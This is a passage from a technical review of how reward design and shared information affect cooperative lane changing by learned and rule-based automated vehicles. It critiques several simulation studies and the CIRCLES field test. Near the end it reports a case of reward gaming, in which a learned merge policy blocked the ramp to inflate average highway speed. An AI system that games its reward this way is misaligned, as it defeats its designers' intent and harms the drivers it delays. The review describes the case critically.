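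Another approach, value decomposition, trains a network to split the team's expected reward into a part for each vehicle. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses one such method, QMIX, to teach automated vehicles lane changes that help them form platoons. QMIX was also one of the methods that failed to settle in the route-choice experiment described earlier, so splitting the reward does not guarantee that vehicles learn well together. The platooning study notes that most learned lane-changing models still optimise only for the vehicle making the decision.

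A simpler compromise is to penalize a vehicle individually only for harm that designers can trace to it. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), a vehicle loses 5 points if it makes another vehicle brake hard. Every sudden brake within 50 metres of the merge subtracts a further point from the joint reward only, because the designers hold all vehicles responsible for poor flow.

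### How large a lane-change penalty should be

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a lane-change penalty with a term for flow. At each step, every car on their simulated highway received

reward = (actual speed − desired speed) / (highest speed − lowest speed) − α × (1 if it changes lane, otherwise 0) + q

They tried twelve values of α, from 0 to 48, on roads with two to six lanes and at several inflow rates. They ran each condition ten times and chose the α that gave the highest average speed. The best α rose with the inflow and fell with the number of lanes. Restraint therefore helped most where cars had the least room, which fits the evidence that lane changes do little harm in sparse traffic.

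In another test, an accident obstructed a three-lane road for more than an hour. With α at 8, most of the stop-and-go waves disappeared and traffic recovered to more than 15 metres per second before the simulation ended, whereas with α at 0 the bottleneck remained. The benefit therefore extended beyond the training conditions, which included only a road without accidents.

The researchers call α = 0 the non-cooperative strategy, but its reward still includes the flow term q, so their comparison isolates the effect of the lane-change penalty. To test whether a shared reward works better than a selfish one, they would need to train another policy without q. Given the credit problem, the cars may have learned very little from q, in which case nearly all of the coordination came from the penalty.

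The cars also had little chance to learn which lane changes were harmful. Each car's view extended from 15 metres ahead of its front to 5 metres behind its front. Since the car was 4 metres long, it could see only 1 metre past its rear, so it could not see the driver who would have to brake. A policy with this view can learn to change lanes less often, but it cannot tell whether a fast car is approaching a gap from behind.

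The largest penalties nearly ban lane changes. As long as speeds stay between the two limits in the formula, the speed term lies between −1 and 0 at each step. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, a faster lane can therefore add at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 to a car's total discounted reward. When α is 16 or more, a car can never recover the penalty through its own speed.

### A learned balance between a car and its neighbours

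Peng and colleagues avoid choosing the weight by hand. In their method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), a vehicle's reward combines its own with the average for vehicles within a set distance:

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward of neighbours

One vehicle has more influence on an average over a few neighbours than on an average over everyone, so the credit problem is less severe. The program learns φ in two alternating steps. First, the vehicles improve their policies under the current mix. The program then estimates how a small change in φ would have affected the total reward of all vehicles, and adjusts φ to increase that total. It learns a mean and a spread for φ instead of a single value, so the weight given to neighbours' rewards varies between vehicles.

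The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destination, averaged over eight training runs.

| Reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 71 | 60 | 83 | 72 | 61 |
| Neighbours' average only | 66 | 67 | 57 | 72 | 6 |
| Average of all vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned mix (CoPO) | 74 | 79 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

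The learned mix did best in every scene, although its advantage at the roundabout was smaller than the variation between runs. Its advantage was largest at the intersection, where selfish vehicles rushed into the middle and blocked each other. Vehicles trained with CoPO learned to queue, give way and reverse to make room, though some also cut in.

Besides using a different reward from selfish training, CoPO adds networks that estimate the neighbours' and the group's future rewards, so a fairer comparison keeps the method and changes only φ. When the researchers held φ close to zero, which makes vehicles nearly selfish, success rates were 6 to 26 percentage points lower than with learned values of φ.

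These scenes mainly test whether vehicles give way to each other, and whether vehicles reach their destinations is not a measure of traffic flow. The bottleneck, where 20 vehicles must pass through a narrow section, comes closest to a lane closure. None of the scenes is an open motorway where drivers change lanes just to go faster.

### Automated cars that make room for others

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, studied a highway merge with four automated cars and 20 simulated human drivers. Their reward separates concern for other automated cars, which they call cooperation, from concern for human drivers, which they call sympathy:

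reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × (sin θ × reward of automated cars + cos θ × reward of human drivers)

They set θ to 45 degrees, which weights both groups equally. Nearby human drivers count more than distant ones, and a successful merge earns a bonus weighted about ten times as heavily as the other terms. To limit the problems caused by many cars learning at once, they trained one car at a time while keeping the others' policies fixed, then copied the improved policy to the rest.

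When all four automated cars were altruistic, the merge failed in 12.2 percent of test episodes, compared with 74.4 percent when only one was altruistic. Vehicles travelled farther on average, 334 metres instead of 269. When all four were selfish, or cared only about other automated cars, human drivers failed to merge in most episodes. The best value of φ lay between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

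In one example, an automated car slowed down, moved left to open a gap for the merging driver, and later moved back to the right to pass a slower vehicle. The first lane change delayed the car, so a selfish policy would have no incentive to make it. A flat penalty for lane changes would discourage it even more.

The results probably overstate what altruism would achieve on an ordinary road. The researchers chose starting positions in which the merge needed help from all four cars, and left out those that made it trivial or impossible. Cars in the simulator cannot stop on the ramp, so a failed merge ends in a crash. The large bonus also rewards the cars for bringing about a specific event, and there is no comparable event to reward when a lane change delays a dozen drivers by two seconds each.

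In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) extended the reward to other goals, such as leaving the highway, and trained the cars among conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers. The aggressive drivers follow MOBIL with a politeness factor of zero and will make a follower brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, three times the usual limit. A separate safety check replaces any action that would soon lead to a collision.

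### Selfish and pro-social planning

A controller that plans ahead does not have to learn who caused a delay, because it predicts the effects of each option. Larsson, Keskin and colleagues (2021), in *Pro-social control of connected automated vehicles in mixed-autonomy multi-lane highway traffic*, designed one that compares staying in lane, moving left and moving right. For each option it finds the best accelerations over the next 40 steps, using a car-following formula to predict how the drivers behind will respond. It then chooses the option with the lowest cost. The part of the cost that concerns speed is the sum over those steps of

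(own speed − target speed)² + κ × sum over followers of (their speed − target speed)²

Similar terms discourage hard or jerky acceleration. The controller is selfish when κ is 0. Larsson and colleagues describe κ = 1 as pure altruism, although this formula would then weight the car and each follower equally. A rescaled formula in their appendix gives κ the opposite meaning, so it is unclear how much weight the altruistic car gives itself.

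In a single-lane test, where lane changes were impossible, the car in front repeatedly braked and accelerated. The selfish controller reduced total acceleration by 3.4 percent compared with simulated human driving, and the altruistic controller reduced it by a further 2.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from better planning.

In a three-lane simulation where the controller could also change lanes, altruism made traffic smoother, but the automated cars' own acceleration was 20 percent higher than under the selfish controller. Average speeds hardly changed, and because the road was a closed loop with a fixed number of vehicles, neither did flow. On this evidence, altruistic planning makes traffic more comfortable but does not increase flow.

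The controller did worse when a quarter to a half of the vehicles were automated, partly because each automated car treated the others as human drivers. Larsson and colleagues suggest that future controllers base the weight given to other vehicles on traffic density, since altruism may be unnecessary when traffic flows freely.

### Marginal cost in route choice

Marginal-cost rewards have had a more direct test in route choice. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, returned to the network with two roads and 22 commuters, where ten selfish learners had made everyone's trips longer. Written in terms of travel times, their new reward is

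reward = −(own travel time) − β × sum over other vehicles of tanh(delay caused to that vehicle)

To find the delays each automated car caused, the researchers simulated the same day again without that car and compared travel times. The tanh function limits any one vehicle's contribution to between −1 and 1.

With selfish rewards, the automated cars' trips averaged 62–66 seconds, depending on the learning method, and the human drivers' trips averaged 64–70 seconds. When the reward included the effect on all drivers, the averages fell to 58–59 seconds for the automated cars and 51–52 seconds for the human drivers. With two of the three learning methods, the cars were close to the best solution after about 100 simulated days. Including only the effect on other automated cars worked about as well.

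The automated cars also gained, because there was no conflict of interest on this network. The marginal cost gave them a clearer signal without requiring any sacrifice. The researchers argue that their reward leaves the user optimum unchanged, but they assume in their proof that an action which benefits one car also benefits the others. That assumption fails in a social dilemma, where the purpose of the reward is to change what selfish drivers would do.

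Their second test used the real street network of Saint-Arnoult, where the user optimum and the system optimum differ. Ten of 111 travellers had automated cars. Including the effect on all drivers in the reward reduced the total travel time from 27,493.9 to 27,488.8 seconds. This reduction of about 5 seconds, in more than seven hours of driving, is smaller than the standard deviation of the total with selfish cars, which was about 16 seconds. Six of the ten automated cars had shorter trips, but most of the group's gain came from one car whose trip was 7 seconds shorter. The human drivers' combined travel time rose by about 2 seconds. *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version, presents the same totals as an improvement, but the difference is too small to show that the system as a whole improved.

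The number of extra simulations also limits the method. Ten cars with two routes each have 1,024 possible combinations, and covering all of them takes 10,240 additional runs. Lane changing would involve many more combinations, because each car makes a new choice every second or so.

### Tests that change only the reward

Lane-changing studies rarely change only the reward. A recent exception is *PALCAS* (2026), which presents a system that advises automated vehicles on lane changes. *PALCAS* reports substantially worse overall performance when only the part of the reward that guides lane changes by priority is removed. Without that part, the system's efficiency score stayed at about 25.7 whether 5, 10 or 20 percent of vehicles were automated. But the system is for highways with several entrances and exits, where many lane changes are mandatory, and the test does not compare selfish and coordinated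 policies for discretionary lane changes.

A clear test would compare at least four policies trained on the same road with the same learning method: one selfish, one with only a lane-change penalty, one with only a reward that counts other vehicles, and one with both. Measuring traffic flow under each would show whether counting other vehicles improves flow beyond what a lane-change penalty achieves.

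### How coordinated rewards go wrong

A badly chosen reward can make cars too reluctant to change lanes. On the two-lane ring, flow at several densities was highest when all cars changed lanes freely, and on the uphill expressway that Patire and Cassidy studied, moves into an emptier lane relieved congestion. A high flat penalty on lane changes would prevent these useful moves along with the harmful ones. Giving too much weight to other vehicles' rewards can be equally harmful. In the parking lot that Peng and colleagues studied, only 6 percent of vehicles reached their destination when each vehicle's reward was based only on its neighbours' rewards.

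A weight that suits one traffic state may also be wrong for the next. Wang, Hu and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing α in all conditions, and a motorway can pass through many of those conditions in a single rush hour. Adjusting the weight to density would help only partly, because in the ring study, lane changes at the same density harmed smoothly flowing traffic but helped traffic that was already jammed.

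CoPO learns its weight separately for each scene. When the researchers changed the number of vehicles after training, its policies coped better than selfish ones at the roundabout and the intersection, but every method had some trouble in the parking lot. *Trust-MARL* (2025), a method for merging, lets the weight vary while the car drives:

reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × trust-weighted average of neighbours' rewards

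Here λ rises with the car's trust that its neighbours will cooperate. This may protect a considerate car from drivers who would exploit it, but trust is a poor indicator of whether the next lane is full.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the assumption, in earlier rewards based on social value orientation, that a car can take account of another driver's goals. A car can usually infer whether another driver is safe and comfortable, but not where that driver is going or how urgently, so it might move over for a lorry whose driver is content to follow. A simulator can supply these goals during training, but the trained policy still has to act without them.

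Finally, a learning program may earn a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated merge in which the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all cars. A car using the learned policy stopped on the ramp and stayed there, blocking the cars behind it. Highway traffic stayed fast, which kept the average speed high, while the delay on the ramp grew without limit. In an invented example, 90 cars at 30 metres per second and ten at a standstill average 27 metres per second, which is higher than the average if all 100 cars merge and drive at 25.

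A reward for flow has the same weakness if it counts only vehicles on the main road. *Z-Merge* (2025), another method for merging, discourages blocking on both the main road and the acceleration lane with a penalty equal to the logarithm of their combined queue length. But because of the logarithm, growth from 10 to 20 raises the penalty no more than growth from 1 to 2, so the penalty does little to discourage making a long queue longer.

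The marginal-cost reward for route choice has a similar gap, because tanh levels off after about 2 seconds of delay. A car with this reward would delay one driver by a minute, which counts as 1, rather than delay three drivers by 2 seconds each, which counts as 2.9.

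## Coordination through shared information

A car trained to avoid delaying others still needs information about which vehicles its lane change will delay. The cars that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained with a lane-change penalty could sense only 1 metre behind them. Better sensors have a much longer range, but they cannot detect what is hidden by a lorry in front or measure what another driver intends to do. Radio communication can provide some of both kinds of missing information.

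### What vehicles share, and by what route

Connected vehicles continuously broadcast short messages with their position and speed. Some systems add acceleration, indicator status, destination or planned actions. Engineers call this communication vehicle-to-everything (V2X).

Vehicles can send messages directly to each other, which suits details about close neighbours. They can also communicate through a roadside unit, a radio station that collects reports from a stretch of road and sends back a summary, such as the average speed and density of each lane. The summary covers traffic that no single vehicle can see but doesn't describe individual vehicles.

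A policy can also benefit from information available only during training, in a method called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, an extra network called the critic estimates future rewards from the positions and actions of all the vehicles in the simulator, and these estimates guide changes to the policy. The policy network receives only what its own vehicle will observe on the road, and the designers discard the critic once training ends. This method helps when many vehicles learn at once, because the critic's inputs include a neighbour's sudden lane change, so its estimates need not attribute the resulting delay to its own vehicle's actions. The finished policy needs no radio, but it can account for traffic out of its vehicle's sight only by relying on what usually happens there.

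A radio message is useful only if the receiver knows which vehicle sent it. Satellite positioning can be wrong by 1 to 4 metres, enough to place a car in the wrong lane. Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, simulated a system that matches radio messages with the receiving car's radar readings. The system took 4.5 seconds on average to identify a connected vehicle, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels more than 100 metres. It also misclassified about 6 percent of the connected vehicles ahead as unconnected.

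### Two cars and one gap

Suppose car A in the left lane and car B in the right lane could both move into the same gap in the middle lane. Each car's sensors show that the gap is empty. If only one car moves in, it saves 4 seconds. If both do, they have to brake and return to their lanes, and each loses 3 seconds.

If each car goes half the time, both go in a quarter of encounters, neither goes in another quarter, and one car gets the gap in the remaining half. Their combined gain averages 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.5 seconds. If A instead announces its lane change before it starts to move, B can stay and lose nothing or go and lose 3 seconds. B therefore stays, and the combined gain is 4 seconds every time.

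The encounter is a game of chicken, in which each car's best choice depends on the other's, so even a selfish B can coordinate with A if it knows A's intention.

Announcing a plan does not help if both cars do so at the same moment. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), which concerns automated vehicles at crossings with unreliable radio, points out that even accurate information about positions and intentions does not ensure compatible actions when each vehicle decides for itself. Each car might give way after learning that the other plans to go, then go after learning that the other has given way. The cars also need a rule for ties, such as priority for the car on the left.

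### FORESEE

Shared information can also prevent lane changes that don't benefit even the driver who makes them. *FORESEE* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast car in the left lane beside a long gap in the middle lane. Under the MOBIL rule, the car moves into the gap because it can accelerate immediately, but it soon has to brake behind a slow vehicle. A car that has received the slow vehicle's speed by radio stays in the left lane.

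FORESEE is a hand-written rule, not a learned policy, and comes from Miguel Hernández University in Spain and Toyota's research laboratory in California. It sorts vehicles into lanes by desired speed, the speed each would hold on an empty road. A car takes the speed of the slowest vehicle within 500 metres ahead as the speed of a lane. It then moves right if the right lane is faster than its own, or if

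desired speed < 1.3 × speed of right lane − 0.5 metres per second

The condition for moving left mirrors this, so the car's desired speed must be more than 1.3 times the speed of its present lane, plus the same margin. The car stays put if the two lanes' speeds differ by less than 0.5 metres per second, or if changing lanes would make the car or its new follower brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.

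If the right lane is moving at 22 metres per second, the limit is 28.1. A car with a desired speed of 28 therefore moves right and ends up 6 metres per second below that speed, while a car with a desired speed of 33 does not move right. A selfish driver would not follow this rule, because it puts some vehicles in a slow lane to keep another lane clear for faster ones.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a closed 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction, at densities from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Four-fifths of the vehicles were cars, with an average desired speed of 120 km/h. The rest were trucks, which had an average desired speed of 80 km/h and had to keep out of the left lane. The radio model included lost messages. The baseline was MOBIL with a politeness factor of 1.

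At 20 vehicles per kilometre, average speed was 91.7 km/h with FORESEE and 87.2 km/h with MOBIL. Multiplying the difference by the density gives 90 more vehicles an hour in each lane, or 540 over all six lanes. The researchers report a similar figure, 532, as an increase in road capacity, but strictly this is a 5 percent increase in flow at one density.

The benefit was larger when a stationary obstacle blocked the right lane in each direction. Average speed rose by 8 to 10 percent at densities of up to 30 vehicles per kilometre, and the reported capacity rose by 942 vehicles an hour, or 157 per lane if that figure also covers all six lanes. MOBIL drivers tried to change lanes only when they met the obstacle or its queue, when gaps were scarce. FORESEE vehicles moved over well in advance, and only a sixth to a quarter as many got stuck.

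At the lowest and highest densities, the two rules gave similar speeds on the unobstructed road. Vehicles on a nearly empty road can pass each other anyway, and in very dense traffic there are few gaps to move into. The densities at which FORESEE helped overlap with those at which lane changing on the two-lane ring was a prisoner's dilemma.

FORESEE also needed fewer lane changes than MOBIL. When the researchers lowered MOBIL's threshold so that drivers would move for a smaller gain, the drivers changed lanes more often but came no closer to their desired speeds. Many returned to their old lane within seconds.

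These results do not show how much the radio contributed, because FORESEE differs from MOBIL in both the information a car receives and the lane it is supposed to use. Many countries require drivers to keep to the slow lane unless they are overtaking, which also sorts traffic by speed and needs no radio. The MOBIL baseline had no such rule, and its middle and right lanes had vehicles with similar desired speeds. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also tuned FORESEE's settings on the scenarios they used to test it. FORESEE still sorted traffic into lanes when only half the vehicles followed it, though less sharply. They published no speeds or flows for that case.

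In FORESEE each vehicle still decides alone, so a vehicle that wants to change lanes but finds no gap has to wait. This happened more often as traffic grew denser, except at the highest densities. The researchers suggest that a future version could let vehicles negotiate, with the follower in the new lane slowing down to open a gap. They warn that this braking could disturb dense traffic.

### Learned systems from 2021 to 2023

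In *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas*, Hou and Graf (2021) trained a policy for a weaving section in the SUMO simulator. Half the motorway traffic had to exit, and all the ramp traffic had to join. Each vehicle controlled its lane and acceleration. It received the distance, speed, indicator status and destination of up to six neighbours, which showed, for example, whether the car beside it was about to leave. The table compares the trained vehicles with SUMO's simulated human drivers.

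| Inflow per lane (vehicles per hour) | Flow | Travel time | Stops per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −1.3% | +13.7% | −39.3% |
| 1,200 | +6.2% | −29.0% | −97.0% |
| 1,500 | +14.5% | −42.0% | −91.5% |

The policy trained only at an inflow of 1,200, and Hou and Graf suggest that this made it more cautious than necessary in lighter traffic. Their study measures flow directly, unlike most studies of learned lane changing, but each run lasted only 200 seconds. All the vehicles were automated, and many of their lane changes were mandatory. The study did not include a version of the policy without the neighbours' indicators and destinations, so the results cannot show how much that information helped.

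In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) had automated cars share mainly their rewards. Each car observed the relative positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which sensors could also supply, and received the average reward of itself and its close neighbours. At each of three traffic levels, this local average worked better than an average over all the automated cars, and its advantage grew with the number of vehicles, as expected from the credit problem. In one test, a car slowed down to let another into its lane and then sped up again.

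The published scores do not support the abstract's claim that the method is consistently better than its competitors. In the lightest traffic, its average score was 58.0, against 47.5 for a multi-agent version of Q-learning. At the two higher traffic levels it scored 44.7 and 32.6, while Q-learning scored 51.6 and 48.5, though with much more variation. These scores measure reward rather than traffic flow. Even the highest level had at most 12 vehicles on 520 metres of two-lane road, or about 12 per kilometre of lane, which is below the densities at which the ring study found any dilemma.

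Das and Won (2023), in *LCS-TF*, added a roadside unit that sent each automated car the average speed and density of the whole road segment and of each lane. The car's own sensors covered the nearest 100 metres. The reward included the car's own speed and the average speed of the segment. Das and Won describe their training as centralised, but only in the sense that the cars share one network and pool their experience, without a critic that takes input from all the vehicles.

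A simulation study of a five-lane road compared LCS-TF with two other learned systems. One used the design of Zhou and colleagues, and the other relied on sensors alone.

| Share of learned vehicles | Speed compared with sensors only | Speed compared with Zhou and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9% | +13.7% |
| 60% | +14.6% | +17.8% |

The sensor-only system is the more informative baseline because its reward, according to Das and Won, also takes traffic as a whole into account. Roadside information may therefore explain part of the difference, but the systems also differ in other parts of their rewards and in how they learn.

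Das and Won noticed that some cars stayed in their lane even when changing lanes would have made them faster immediately, which let the vehicles around them speed up. Better information alone would not produce this behavior, because a selfish car with the same roadside data would use it to identify the fastest lane more precisely and move there.

LCS-TF also received each nearby vehicle's "driver imperfection", a simulator setting for how erratically its driver behaves, which a real car could not easily obtain. Traffic may also have been very light. If the 2,160 vehicles entering per hour were the total for all five lanes, each lane had only about 4 vehicles per kilometre at the speed limit, and lane changes rarely delay anyone at that density.

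### Zone summaries and shared intentions

Two newer systems are meant to improve on this by sharing more specific information. *Z-Merge* divides the road around a merge into three zones: the approach, the merge and the ramp. A roadside unit sends each automated car the average speed and density of every zone and the queue lengths. A car on the approach can then make room before it reaches the merge.

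With 20 percent of vehicles automated, average speed was 16.4 metres per second for the system with zone information, compared with 12.2 for a method that also adjusted lanes and gaps but had only local information. At 60 percent, the speeds were nearly equal, at 23.3 and 22.4, but 93 percent of ramp vehicles merged successfully with zone information, compared with 83 percent under the local method. The local method's collision rate at 60 percent automation is inconsistent, at 6.2 percent in the results table and 4.5 percent in the text, though both figures are higher than the 2.7 percent for the system with zone information.

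The main road's inflow in these simulations was 3,600 vehicles an hour per lane, 50% more than an ideal freeway lane can carry. The test therefore shows how the methods perform under extreme overload. The rewards also differ, since the *Z-Merge* reward includes traffic speed across the whole segment and the length of its queues.

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of information because it compares different kinds of communication under a cooperative reward. Each car first broadcasts a compressed version of what it observes, along with the probability it gave to each possible action a moment ago. It then predicts what it will observe over the next two steps, calculates how likely it would be to take each action, and broadcasts those probabilities as its intentions. An attention network weights each incoming message.

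The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which every automated car reached its destination.

| Method | What cars share | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nothing | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| IC3Net | Observations | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| CommNet | Observations | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | Observations | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
| IntNet | Observations and intentions | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

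Sharing observations made little difference on the highway for two of the three older methods. Sharing intentions appears to help most in merging, where cars are most likely to head for the same space. But MAGIC and IC3Net share the same kind of information and their merging results differ by 56 percentage points, so the way a network processes messages also matters a great deal. Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet without intentions, which would have separated the effect of sharing them from the effect of how the network processes messages.

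The baseline without communication also performs surprisingly poorly, given that its cars can see 80 metres in every direction. The reward may partly explain this. The penalty for a collision was 5 points in the other two scenes but only 1 in lane merging, where the researchers noticed that cars using the older methods often favoured speed over safety.

These results are about safety in small groups, so they do not show whether a motorway full of communicating automated cars would carry more traffic. The highway scene had four automated cars and four simulated human drivers, and the merging scene had three and two. Messages reached up to 60 metres and always arrived immediately. Success fell when cars predicted more than two steps ahead. At the intersection, a scheduler chose which cars communicated, and they did about as well using 41 percent of the possible links as they did with constant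 communication.

### Changing lanes to join a platoon

Communication can also give a vehicle a new reason to change lanes. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep its distance from the car ahead, so it reacts only after the gap or the relative speed has changed. Cooperative cruise control also receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio and can respond sooner. Vehicles that follow each other in this way form a cooperative platoon. When few vehicles are connected, a car with this equipment is seldom behind one that can transmit to it, so it may change lanes to get behind one.

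Mu and colleagues, whose team also included Toyota researchers, wrote a rule that lets a car look for a connected vehicle to follow. If the vehicle ahead is not connected but one in the next lane is, the car considers moving in behind it, preferring the lane with the longer platoon. The lane change must still pass MOBIL's tests for safety and for the effect on followers. Like FORESEE, the rule is designed rather than learned.

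When 6 percent of vehicles were connected, half of them automated, the automated cars used cooperative cruise control about 35 percent of the time. Without the lane changes, they used it less than 10 percent of the time, even though they could also cooperate with the second vehicle ahead when the first was not connected. The lane changes had little effect on the rest of the traffic when at most 60 percent of vehicles were connected. Mu and colleagues warn that above 60 percent, the additional lane changes may cause disturbances that cancel some of the benefit.

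The simulations probably understate the disturbance, since the human drivers never changed lanes and so never competed for a gap. They may also miss a benefit of platoons, which can increase capacity by letting vehicles follow more closely. Every automated car had the same desired time gap of 1.2 seconds, whether or not it was in a platoon, and the researchers measured acceleration, fuel use and minimum speed rather than flow.

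### Better information for selfish vehicles

Information lets a vehicle predict the effects of its lane change, and the reward determines whether those effects influence its decision. The next table lists each system's information and reward separately.

| Study | State information shared | Whose outcome the reward or rule counts | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Graf | Neighbours' indicators and destinations | All vehicles in the area, according to the formula | Both |
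| Zhou and colleagues | Positions and speeds nearby | The car and its close neighbours | Mainly reward |
| Das and Won | Speed and density of each lane | The car and the road segment | Both |
| *Z-Merge* | Speed, density and queues by zone | The car and the road segment | Both |
| Parada and colleagues | Observations and intentions | The group of automated cars | Both |
| Mu and colleagues | Position, speed and acceleration | The car, with some weight for two followers | State |
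| Molina-Masegosa and colleagues | Positions and speeds within 500 metres | The whole road, by design | State, with a common rule |

The entry for Hou and Graf is uncertain because their formula sums the rewards of all vehicles in the area, but they also write that rewards are evaluated locally. Das and Won read the speed term as covering only the vehicle's own speed.

None of these studies trained selfish vehicles with and without shared information and compared the flow, so the evidence on whether information alone helps is mostly theoretical. The effect depends on the kind of conflict. Information helps when two cars want the same gap, or when a driver is about to move behind a slow vehicle they haven't seen, because the better-informed choice also benefits the driver.

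Sharing information does not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish driver gains by changing lanes whatever the other driver does. A car that can see farther may even find more opportunities to gain at the expense of others.

Traffic information can create a dilemma in route choice. Tanimoto and Nakamura simulated two kinds of drivers: defectors, who follow the information to get ahead, and cooperators, who ignore it. They found no dilemma at low or high traffic density. At intermediate densities, providing travel times led to a multiplayer game of chicken, in which following the information benefits a driver only while few others do so. More appropriate information removed the dilemma.

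An invented example shows how this can happen. Two roads each take 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on them, so with 600 drivers on the first and 400 on the second, the trips take 16 and 14 minutes. If 100 drivers on the first road learn this and switch, every trip takes 15 minutes, and total travel time falls from 15,200 minutes to 15,000. If 400 drivers act on the same information instead, trips on the second road take 18 minutes and the total rises to 16,800. The drivers who switched are then 2 minutes slower than if they had all ignored the information.

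Broadcasting each lane's speed could have the same effect on a motorway, with every selfish car heading for the lane that was fastest a moment ago. FORESEE reduces this risk because its rule also depends on each vehicle's desired speed, so the same message can lead a truck to move right and a fast car to move left.

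## Cooperative vehicles among selfish ones

A vehicle that holds back to help traffic flow often leaves space that another driver can use. It may keep a long gap to absorb braking ahead, or stay in a slow lane to avoid disturbing a faster one. If a selfish driver takes that space, the cooperative vehicle is still delayed by holding back, but the rest of the traffic may benefit little.

### Gaps that invite cut-ins

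Suppose a cooperative car travels at 25 metres per second and stays 2 seconds, or 50 metres, behind the car ahead. A 5-metre car from the next lane moves into the middle of the gap, leaving 22.5 metres in front of it and 22.5 metres behind. To restore its 2-second gap, the cooperative car must drop back 27.5 metres, which delays it by 1.1 seconds. With one such cut-in a minute, it loses 22 seconds in twenty minutes, and so does every car that stays behind it.

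The car that cut in also freed a place in its old lane, so the road as a whole has not lost that much. The greater loss is the gap in front of the cooperative car, because that car will now have to brake at the next slowdown. If it brakes to rebuild the gap, it may start the disturbance it was trying to prevent.

A selfish policy could learn by trial and error that cutting in ahead of cautious cars benefits it, if it can distinguish them from other cars.

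Human drivers may already treat automated cars this way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 ahead of human drivers, all from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The gap was under 10 metres in 68.0 percent of the cut-ins ahead of automated cars and 51.8 percent of those ahead of human drivers. Drivers cutting in averaged 37.7 km/h ahead of human drivers and 51.7 km/h ahead of automated cars, fast enough to cover 10 metres in 0.7 seconds.

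Alhuraish and colleagues expected this difference because drivers can learn to anticipate an automated car's cautious behaviour. But the data do not show why drivers behaved as they did, and the difference in speed suggests that the two groups of cut-ins may have happened in different traffic. A higher share of short gaps also does not show that drivers cut in more often ahead of automated cars, or that the cut-ins reduced flow.

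*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) uses a theoretical model to link such behaviour to traffic flow. It treats a cut-in as a game between the driver who wants to move and the vehicle behind the gap, and assumes that an aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for longer than a lane change into a large gap. It calculates a lane-changing intensity ε, much like the one in Jin's model, from the frequency and duration of both kinds of lane change. To illustrate with invented values, if cut-ins raised ε from 0.05 to 0.10, the capacity loss under Jin's formula would grow from 4.8 to 9.1 percent.

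*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) describes cooperative controllers that respond to the vehicles behind as well as those ahead, and suggests that followers are less likely to overtake a car that takes their interests into account. That may be true of the driver directly behind, but it doesn't apply to a driver in the next lane who sees a long gap. The controllers are for single-lane traffic, and the paper leaves lane changes to future work.

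### The CIRCLES field test

The largest road test of cooperative driving took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. CIRCLES, a group of universities working with car manufacturers, put 100 cars into the morning rush hour to smooth out stop-and-go waves. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central server estimated traffic conditions ahead and sent each car a target speed, and a controller in the car adjusted its cruise control. People steered the cars, so the test did not involve automated lane changing.

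*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) presents the learned policy that some of the cars used. Early versions were rewarded for the car's own fuel economy and comfort. They opened very large gaps, and even the versions that saved fuel for the controlled car did not reduce total consumption. The researchers then added the fuel use of the 24 human-driven cars behind it to the reward. In simulation, fuel economy improved by 20 percent for the whole group and 27 percent for the controlled car. The researchers gave the policy more information and a longer planning horizon at the same time, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

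The new policy still kept the longest gap its safety rules allowed, so the researchers added a small penalty for long gaps. They had trained the policy in a single lane, where no other vehicle could cut in. In an article on the project, INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, noted that slow driving may open large gaps, which could anger other drivers or let them cut in.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates cut-ins with a model fitted to data from Interstate 24. At each time step, the probability that a car moves in depends on the length of the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead. The researchers used this model only to evaluate their controllers, so the controllers did not learn from cut-ins during training.

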